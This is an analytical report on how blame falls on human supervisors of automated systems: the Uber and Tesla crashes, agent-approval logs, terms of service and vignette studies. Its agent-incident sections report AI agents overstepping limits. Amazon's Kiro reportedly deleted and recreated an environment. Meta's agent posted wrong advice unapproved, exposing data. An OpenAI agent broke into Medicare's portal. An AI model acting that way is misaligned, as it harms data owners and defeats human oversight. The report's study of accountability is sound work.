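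She disputed what she had been looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, and that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Five years later, according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023), her lawyers told the court that she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on the work phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The two accounts put the phones in different places, which doesn't help her case. The camera had also filmed her placing a phone in the bottom of the console before she set off. Reading work messages would still have taken her eyes off the road, but it would have made Uber look worse if the company expected drivers to read them while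 the car was moving.

### Who was charged

Within days of the collision, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez, the safety driver, were possible. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law. Polk also warned that the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen.

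With Uber cleared, the case went back to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

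Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much blame each of them bore.

### How much of the blame was hers

The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only," and there are strong reasons to take this seriously. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, which included spotting jaywalkers, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired. Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She also knew she was supervising experimental software on a public road, where other people would be at risk if she stopped watching.

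Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash, too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an automated car fails, but preventing this crash didn't require an instant response. The figure of less than a second in 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* is roughly the time Vasquez had left after looking up from the console.

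This sets Vasquez apart from the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading information. She could have seen what she needed through the windscreen. When Elish was writing, it was still disputed whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's touch-screen or at a phone. The NTSB's final report has since made Vasquez's case look worse.

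The first argument that Vasquez took on other people's share of the blame is that humans are bad at the job Uber gave her. People who supervise a reliable machine, like pilots in highly automated aircraft, pay less attention to it, and they get worse at catching its failures as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB describes Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect" of it.

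Uber had good reason to know this about its own staff. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, although it seldom checked. One of them, Flavio Beltran, had designed the poster in the Tempe garage that told drivers not to touch their phones. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. When managers showed him the footage, he saw himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing. Both men told Wired that they would not have taken their photos with a second person in the car. Their claim is plausible, although both had lost their jobs over their phone use and had an interest in making it.

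Vasquez was distracted throughout the trip. But Uber's engineers and managers also had time to consider their decisions to turn off the Volvo's emergency braking, delay their own system's braking and remove the second person from the car. Each decision made the remaining driver's attention matter more. Her lawyer told the court that "it was not a question of if but when" with a driver alone in the car.

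The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The objection goes too far, since a lapse can be both typical and the cause of a crash. But ranking Vasquez's lapse above the other factors affects how readers interpret the finding. Although the NTSB says it does not assign blame, Billeaud's news report changed "probable cause" to the "main cause".

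The NTSB made six recommendations, addressed to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies and Uber. It addressed none to safety drivers, presumably because telling people to pay attention had already failed.

Vasquez is at most a partial example of a moral crumple zone. She had little control over the software but a great deal over where she looked, so she deserved a substantial share of the blame. Prosecutors' decision to charge only her is harder to defend, because Uber's decisions had left a distracted driver as the last protection for anyone crossing the road. The county attorney said that the sentence reflected mitigating as well as aggravating factors, so the court may have considered some of this, but a lighter sentence for Vasquez didn't hold anyone at Uber accountable.

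### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

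McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides' estate, who then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame, that the car had no defect and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". This position is reasonable, because a driver who hunts for a phone on the floor at 62 mph is dangerous in any car, and if McGee had been driving an old car with no automation, few people would have blamed its maker. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had put it on the road "before it was ready and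 before it was safe".

The jury could accept both accounts. McGee failed in his duty to watch the road, and Tesla had a separate duty not to sell a defective product. A system that steers for the driver makes it more tempting to look away, so its maker can foresee that some drivers will. If the maker could reasonably have guarded against this and didn't, the driver's inattention is partly a result of the defect, and it would be odd for it to excuse the maker entirely. Both failures can also pass the test of causation that Porter and colleagues suggest, because the crash may have required both a driver who looked away and a car that kept going.

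Jurors do not publish their reasons, so this is only one way to interpret the verdict. Comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility by percentage, allowed them to split the blame between the driver and the carmaker. If they had had to choose one, they might well have named McGee.

The money was divided very differently from the fault. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation, slightly more of it to Angulo than to Benavides' estate, and added $200 million in punitive damages for the two to split, so punitive damages made up over four-fifths of the $243 million total. Tesla said it should owe no punitive damages because it had not shown the "reckless disregard for human life" that Florida law requires. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla was expected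 to appeal, so the award was not yet final.

One jury's decision to assign Tesla 33 percent of the fault is weak evidence of how much blame it morally deserved, and another jury might have chosen a very different figure. But the verdict shows that a supplier can require a human to supervise, warn that the human is responsible, and still have to pay when the human fails.

Criminal law divides blame less finely, because prosecutors decide whom to charge and courts do not assign guilt by percentage. In 2022 California prosecutors charged another Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. Billeaud describes it as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated driving system. In both states prosecutors charged the driver. The plaintiffs in Florida could sue Tesla instead, and had good reason to, since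 McGee had already settled and Tesla had far more money.

### Keeping the supervisor or removing the role

Carmakers that keep a human supervisor face the same hand-over problem as autopilot makers. Someone who hasn't been driving has to look up, work out what is happening and act, all in the time an ordinary driver would need just to act.

An alert makes it much easier for a driver to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's software disengaged and sounded an alert, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Before the crash itself, she got no useful alert and had to realise for herself that the software had missed something. In Volvo's simulation, the car's factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's system. That might still have been too late for someone who needed three seconds, though the Volvo would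 also have braked by itself.

Google ran into the hand-over problem in 2013, when it let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes. It told them to watch the road and be ready to take over. Instead they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep on the highway. According to Wired, Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided that its cars must not rely on a human driver at all. Elish writes that Google changed course after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the hand-over problem. There is little reason to expect customers to be more attentive than these employees, who worked for the company that built the car and knew that it was experimental.

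Whether a car needs a supervising driver affects who is held responsible for a crash. If it does, police and prosecutors look first at the driver, and the supplier is usually held responsible only if someone sues it and proves a defect. When a car needs no supervision, nobody inside was supposed to be watching the road, so investigators go directly to the company that built or ran the car. British legislation gives the person in the driver's seat immunity for how an approved automated car drives itself.

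A company that removes the driver will not necessarily face the penalties a driver would have faced. If the car that killed Herzberg had been driverless, and Polk had taken the same view of Uber, prosecutors would have had nobody to charge. Her family could still have sued, and a large payment might do more to change a company's behaviour than probation for one of its drivers. But a payment would not satisfy people who think a death like hers calls for criminal punishment.

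Blame can also shift to people outside the car. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars that attributed nearly all the crashes to human drivers, many of whom had rear-ended a Google car. Elish suggests that the Google cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case those drivers took blame for a shared failure. Similarly, of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in autonomous mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Neither company's figures show whether the automated cars were braking oddly or the people behind them were following too closely.

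Suppliers have reasons to keep a supervisor anyway. Software that isn't ready to drive alone needs someone to catch its mistakes, and Uber could hardly have tested its cars on public roads in 2018 with nobody in them. Regulation can give suppliers another reason. Under an order that Arizona's governor signed on 1 March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that they could reach a reasonably safe state, for example by stopping, if the software failed. A company with a person in the car didn't have to declare anything, so Uber, which always had one, filed no declaration. Arizona asked less of the company because it had a safety driver, but didn't check whether she could do what the state was relying on her to do.

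After the crash, Uber kept its safety drivers but gave them more help. It went back to putting two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes made a crash less likely and made it fairer to blame the driver if one happened. A safety driver who kept watching television despite a chime and a colleague in the next seat would have a much weaker defence than Vasquez did.

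## How approving an agent's action becomes a ground for blame

Rafaela Vasquez never approved anything, so investigators had to use camera footage and streaming records to work out what she had been doing. The office manager is easier to blame because the coding agent's log has a line with her name, the time and the word "approved".

That line is accurate. Whether it shows that she decided to delete three years of customer records depends on what happened before and after the click, and other people controlled most of that.

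### From the request to the log

The agent writes the approval request. Coding agents often attach a short description to the command they propose, and the description comes from the same language model that wrote the command. If the model has mistaken customer records for duplicates, its description will probably call them duplicates too, so it is unlikely to help the approver catch the mistake. The agent also determines how much goes into one request. A script that deletes 4,000 files may need only one approval, the same as a command that lists them. The manager controlled only the wording of her original instruction.

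The supplier's designers decide what the window displays. They could include the whole script, a list of the files it would delete, or a warning that nobody can undo the deletion, but the manager sees only a file name. The log may well contain the full script, since text costs almost nothing to store, and that fuller record can count against her. Her boss opens the log the next morning, finds a delete command on line 40 and wonders how she missed it, although it was never on her screen.

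All she did was click to approve, and what that click means depends partly on what she would have faced if she had refused. She would have had to sort the files by hand or find a colleague who reads code. Refusing can also have social consequences at work. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed a recruiting director whose team usually follows an AI system's recommendations. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said. His system only recommends, but someone who keeps rejecting an agent's requests is in much the same position, since approving them needs no explanation until something goes wrong.

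Employers can add to this pressure without mentioning approvals, and an ordinary approval log does not record it. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for its coding agent, Kiro, and tracked adoption closely. An engineer can meet that goal and still check everything, but careful checking takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

If the log shows when the request appeared and when the manager clicked, a reader can work out how long she took. Reading a file name takes about two seconds, and thirty uneventful approvals that afternoon had given her no reason to slow down, but a two-second approval still looks careless. A record of the requests she rejected would help her more than the timing, because someone who turned down five requests was evidently paying some attention.

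The supplier decides what the log stores, and the employer often decides who reads it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise account may have access to logs of how staff use it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), an employer may be able to monitor even an account that someone opened individually, if they used a work email address. The people who judge the manager may therefore be able to open the log themselves, while she has to ask them for it.

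Once the harm has happened, people can easily go from saying that the manager approved the action to saying that she decided on it. But her click is ambiguous, like Tesla's turn signal. She meant "I want this job done", while her employer and the supplier both have an interest in reading it as "I have checked this step and it is safe".

The log is still useful evidence. It can settle a user's complaint that the agent never asked, and a person who saw a clear warning about customer records and clicked anyway has little to complain about. But an ordinary log would record her click and the office manager's in the same way.

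### What users accept before any prompt appears

Before the office manager clicked, someone at her firm had probably already agreed to terms of service. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI added a section on agents to its Service Terms on 30 September 2026. In the version of 13 November, the section applies to "dots and related agentic features", which act on a user's behalf. Users are "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. If an agent buys something, the user is responsible for the purchase and has to take any errors to the bank or payment provider.

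Anthropic's consumer terms, in force since 8 October 2025, are similar. They define "Actions" as things its services do for the user, such as manipulating software or processing data, and make the user responsible for "all Actions". Users acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that users should not rely on them without "independently confirming their accuracy". This is sensible advice for a spreadsheet but harder to follow for a deletion, because the user would have to check it beforehand by reading the script.

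Neither company makes the user's responsibility depend on approval. Under OpenAI's wording, the user is responsible for what the agent does on their behalf whether or not it asked first. If the office manager's agent had deleted the records without a prompt, the same clause would have applied. Approval probably serves mainly to persuade people that the result is fair. Many people would feel that a customer who clicked "approve" deserves to lose her records, but few would feel that way if the only reason was a clause she never read.

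The terms differ more on what the supplier owes when things go wrong. The first column below comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which do not apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have separate terms. The business column comes from an undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* that a newer agreement has probably replaced.

| | OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | OpenAI, businesses (undated) |
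|---|---|---|---|
| Most the supplier will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Promise about the product | None | None | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Claims by outsiders | Individuals do not have to cover OpenAI's costs | The user covers Anthropic's costs from claims related to using the service or its Actions | OpenAI covers claims that the service infringes intellectual property; the customer covers some others |

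Suppose the office manager's firm had paid $600 for the agent over the past year. Under these business terms, it could recover at most $600 for losing three years of customer records, unless it could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The promise about documentation could help a business whose agent deletes files without showing the prompt that the documentation describes, but it does not help the manager's firm, because the prompt appeared. A court might not enforce such limits, and both companies acknowledge that some places do not allow them.

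OpenAI has accepted more risk elsewhere. It promises to cover Enterprise customers against claims that ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored its safety features. The section on agents contains no comparable promise about their actions.

There is a good case for making users responsible. They choose how much access to give the agent, and they can find out which folder holds the only copy of the customer records, which OpenAI cannot know. A supplier that insured every customer against every deletion would have to charge more or restrict what its agents can do. This argument is strong for access and backups but weak for the contents of the prompt, which only the supplier can change.

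Kroll and colleagues complain that many approaches to AI safety leave operators and users to notice and control risk, and end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers or consumers. The business terms add another step, because "you" in them means the firm, which is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its staff do. The office manager's firm, rather than the manager herself, took on the duty to the supplier of reviewing the agent's work. The firm then left that duty, perhaps without anyone saying so, to whoever happened to see the prompt.

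### Amazon's engineer and Meta's employee

The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, linked a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, to the AI coding agent Kiro. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. After the newspaper's report, Amazon blamed the outage on "user error".

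A spokesperson repeated to The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and added that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions attached to an account, so an agent working under the engineer's role could presumably do anything the role allowed.

Amazon did not say that the engineer had approved the deletion. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", which suggests that nobody had. Someone had either turned the confirmation prompts off or clicked through them, and Amazon's public statements don't settle which. The spokesperson still mentioned that the prompts are on by default. A supplier can use the existence of such prompts against a user without showing that one appeared.

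Amazon's case is stronger than the phrase "user error" suggests. If a role allows someone to delete a live system, a tired human with that role could delete it too, and limits on access work whether or not the AI is right. Amazon also said the disruption was tiny, affecting only a service for tracking spending in one of 39 regions. It said no customer had contacted the company about the disruption, and called the Financial Times' claim of a second affected event "entirely false".

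But Amazon also said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error but did not. The phrase "broader than expected" also doesn't specify who set up the role or who expected it to be narrower. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that the AI tools had an operator's permissions, and that Amazon did not require a second person to review such changes before the incidents. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That fix is sensible, but it changes a company procedure, which suggests that the lack of required review was at least as much to blame as the engineer.

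Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, would agree with Amazon that people, not machines, are responsible for an agent's permissions. They argue that when an agent deletes a live system, the deletion reflects human choices about permissions, training and deployment. Amazon singled out only the permissions in its statement.

Blaming "user error" protected the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells by subscription. It did not shift any cost to an outside customer, because the engineer worked for Amazon. Protecting the product's reputation in this way fits Elish's account, except that Amazon named nobody, so the engineer probably suffered less publicly than Vasquez did.

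At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum by itself. A report in The Verge, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, says that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer. An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data that they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

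The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, attributed it to a rogue agent that had acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, a short news summary from Particle.news, reports that the spokesperson also said the agent had done nothing technical beyond posting, and that changes humans made afterwards had caused the exposure.

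Meta's explanation is true but incomplete. The employee who followed the advice made the changes personally, which is more control than the office manager ever had, and people who change access to sensitive data should check advice from any source. But the explanation starts with the employee's mistake and leaves out that the agent had already posted its answer without anyone's approval. If the agent had shown the answer only to the engineer, as intended, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the mistake before a colleague relied on it.

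### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, says the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

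Nobody appears to have approved the break-in, and the criticism went to OpenAI rather than to an approver. OpenAI found the break-in weeks later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No company could have people approve each step of that many runs.

Much of it concerned the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI's staff described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server and said they had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. The Australian side was slow as well. Agency staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

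The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious at OpenAI for taking months to disclose the breach. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach gave it another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The consequences for OpenAI have so far been mainly political.

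The three incidents fit the idea that companies take the blame when there is no human to point to, but they also differ in other ways that might explain who took the blame. OpenAI had built the agent, run it and set its task. The victim was a national government, which could get Altman's attention and had never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service. Amazon had also built and run its own agent, yet it blamed a user, so being both supplier and deployer doesn't by itself stop a company from blaming someone else. Amazon may have been able to do so because an engineer was using the agent, or because the harm was so small that few outsiders cared to argue.

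Suppose instead that an OpenAI customer had been running the agent, and one of the customer's employees had approved a request to "query the Medicare statistics portal". Albanese would presumably still have called Altman. But OpenAI could have answered that a person had authorized the query, and the employee's name would have been in the log.

### Consumers, employees and contractors

A consumer who approves an agent's action usually picked the product, accepted the terms and owns whatever the agent might destroy. Nikolay Tolochko, whose project file Google's Antigravity deleted, had no boss pressing him to use the agent. He could have refused any request and lost only some time. This makes it fairer to hold consumers responsible for the access they grant, but they also have nobody to train them or to share the loss if the supplier refuses to pay.

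The employer typically chooses the agent and its settings without the employee's involvement, and usually pays if outsiders are harmed. The employee risks a reprimand, a lost job or a reputation for carelessness. The fullest evidence of what this position is like comes from people who work with older kinds of AI system.

Lee and colleagues spoke to 16 American workers for about an hour and a half each, at their workplaces. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five had jobs that AI systems scheduled or otherwise directed, from restaurant crew to a marketing manager. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles:

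- **Assistant.** The system flags or suggests something and a professional decides. A radiologist said, "We make the final call".
- **Arbiter.** The system decides and the worker explains. Loan software approved or refused applications, and bankers told the customers.
- **Manager.** The system sets what workers are expected to do. Restaurant crew got their stations from scheduling software, and someone came in weekly to check that they followed it.

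The bankers' position was the most uncomfortable. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The software approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, circumstances the software gave them little way to take into account. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI.

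An approver formally has the authority that the bankers lacked. The office manager could have clicked "reject", much as the radiologist could have disagreed with the software. But the radiologist could examine the scan for a reason to disagree, whereas the manager had only a file name. In practice she was closer to the bankers, since she had to answer for a decision she had no means of judging. Her position was arguably worse, because the bankers could at least say truthfully that the system had decided.

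The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Almost every example of a role came from one line of work, so the study can't show whether the bankers' frustration came from the arbiter role or from banking. The researchers did not interview the customers, the systems' designers or the executives who bought them. None of the systems was an agent that asks permission to run commands. The bankers complained mainly about having to explain decisions and said less about punishment, so the interviews are better evidence of accountability without control than of blame.

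*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes much the same arrangement at a large German bank, which Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić followed from 2019 to 2025. Loan officers could not override the bank's AI system but had to justify its decisions to customers. The system gave them a few bullet points, which often made little sense. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

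Many officers were afraid of losing their standing as experts, so they hid their confusion and gave customers familiar banking reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when the system had not used them. Customers often left confused, and some moved to another bank.

These officers helped expose themselves to blame. A customer who hears "your credit history is weak" from a loan officer has no reason to suspect that software made the decision. Nobody forced the officers to invent reasons, but "I don't know, the computer refused you" would have made them look useless. An approver may feel the same temptation. The office manager might rather say she checked the script and missed something than admit that she approves scripts she can't read.

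Being answerable doesn't necessarily make people check harder, either. According to *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that discusses both studies, the Harvard Business Review article also found that the duty to explain decisions tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer when employees could not keep learning from the people they explained them to. If this also happens with agents, an office manager who is told she will answer for every deletion may give more careful-sounding explanations but approve just as many deletions.

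The same post quotes MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, which in September 2026 advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision". They also urged companies to govern the whole system, including its developers and the firm that deploys it. But a company can name a human quickly, and the post's author fairly points out that courts, regulators and newspapers will look for that name first.

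Blame sometimes shifts from people to the AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, studied more than 1,200 managers and found that calling an AI agent an "employee" lowered the share of accountability for errors that they placed on individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the share they placed on the AI by 8. The managers also identified 18 percent fewer errors. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported this as the machine taking the blame. Calling an agent an employee could therefore slightly reduce the blame that falls on the people who approve its actions, but they would also catch fewer errors.

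Contractors have the weakest position of the three, though there is little evidence about them. Medsker and Virmani argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on people who correct their mistakes out of sight, such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short-term contracts. They say these workers may also be exposed to liability. A contractor who approves an agent's actions for a client usually did not choose the agent, and is not the customer under the supplier's terms. The rule that makes employers liable for their staff's wrongs often does not cover independent contractors. The client can also end the contract without finding anyone at fault, and the contractor may lose access to the log the same day.

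## Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

Amazon and Meta had reputations to protect when they attributed their incidents to human error. Psychologists have tested whether people with nothing at stake also tend to blame the human. They usually ask volunteers to read a short invented story, called a vignette, and rate how much each party is to blame. Volunteers get slightly different versions at random, so a consistent difference in ratings should come from the detail the researchers changed.

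This method can show that people blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake, but not that they blame the human too much, because a human may deserve more blame than a machine that could not have chosen otherwise. The most useful experiments on moral crumple zones therefore keep one party's conduct the same and change something else, such as who shares the controls.

### Cars with two drivers

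Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about stories in which a car has two drivers and someone dies. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and should step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either one can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is roughly a machine driving while a human watches, and Toyota's Guardian system is roughly a human driving while a machine watches.

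In some stories, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian. Readers blamed the secondary driver more than the primary driver, by about 64 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. It made almost no difference whether the secondary driver was a human or a machine.

In the other stories, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have failed. Readers blamed the human more than the machine, though the size of the difference varied a lot between the five studies.

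| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for a human driver when both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Car hits five pedestrians when it could have hit one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article about a fatal crash | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | The same mock news article | 2.6 |

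In the first three studies the score combines blame with how far each driver seemed to have caused the death.

The gap arose mainly because readers blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the first study, a machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 68 when a second machine was supposed to be watching it, and 57 when a human was. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76, against 60 for a car with a human supervisor. The machine made the same mistake each time. Readers rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could blame the human fully without lowering the machine's score. The machine's lower score when a human was involved is the closest result in these experiments to the protective effect that Elish describes.

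The results fit less well with the idea that blame goes to whoever acted last. The secondary driver had the final chance to prevent the death, but its blame score ranged from 7 points below the primary driver's to 2 points above, depending on the study. Whether a driver was human affected blame more consistently than whether it had the last chance to act. But the secondary driver in these stories did nothing, and people may notice an approver's click more easily than a failure to grab the wheel.

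Awad and Levine predict that juries will be biased toward absolving carmakers when both the car and the driver have failed, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. Their fifth study casts doubt on this prediction. It used the same mock articles as the fourth, so the drop in bias from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects who was answering. Jurors come from the general public, and the sample that best represented the public showed the smallest bias. The direction was fairly stable, since 33 of the 40 demographic groups they compared blamed the human more, but expert testimony might easily erase a gap of 2.6 points out of 100.

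### A manual mode that came too late to help

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to nominal approval. They varied whether a person could take control, while the machine made the same mistake either way.

In one of the experiments described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car drives more safely than humans do, but one day it swerves into traffic and severely injures two people. Half the readers were told that the car could only drive itself, and the rest that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, readers rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they felt. They condemned the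 owner more when the car had a manual mode, and held the manufacturer less liable.

The same thing happened with a surgical robot that cut into a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour, and a stock-picking program that put all of a widow's money into a company that went bankrupt within hours. According to Arnestad and colleagues, people assign this extra blame even when the human lacks the time or ability to take control.

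A further experiment with 454 Americans looked at why. When the car had a manual mode, readers saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it. Both judgments were associated with more blame, and the owner was still blamed when the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake. People seem to judge manual mode by whether it might have prevented that one accident, even if using it regularly would have caused more crashes.

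The "reject" button probably has a similar effect on how people see the office manager, because they can easily picture her clicking it. She may even look worse than the car owner, who didn't use a control, because she pressed a button seconds before the records disappeared. But a reader who knows that the window showed only a file name may find it harder to imagine why she would have refused.

In all of these scenarios, readers still held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human, although the manual mode shifted some of the blame to the human. Dinerstein reports the direction of these changes but not their size. He also describes a survey in which most of 97 Americans wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10 percent more and the car drove better without it. Customers may well want confirmation prompts for the same reason, and would then be paying for a feature that makes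 them seem more to blame.

### Drivers who had little chance of reacting

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver is badly placed to take over. They recruited 250 people with driving licences, of whom 238 passed the attention checks. In each story, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters a situation it can't handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

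The researchers varied what Robyn had been doing. In one version she was watching the road, and in the others she was looking for a podcast, reading news articles, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Readers rated how aware she was and how able she was to take control, and then how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were, each out of 100.

The researchers' statistical model put the car's responsibility rating 65 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's 56 points below hers. Readers understood that distraction made her less able to respond, but they didn't hold her less responsible because of it. If one reader rated her 10 points more able than another reader did, the model predicted less than one extra point of responsibility, and the true figure could easily be zero. It also made no clear difference whether she had chosen to read the news or her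 mind had drifted. Readers didn't shift responsibility to the manufacturer when she was less able to act.

Participants' written comments help explain this. Many said that Robyn should have been supervising, that she had chosen to use a partially automated car, or that the manual described what to expect. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held her less responsible. Only a small minority regularly drove such cars, so most had little or no experience of the task they were judging.

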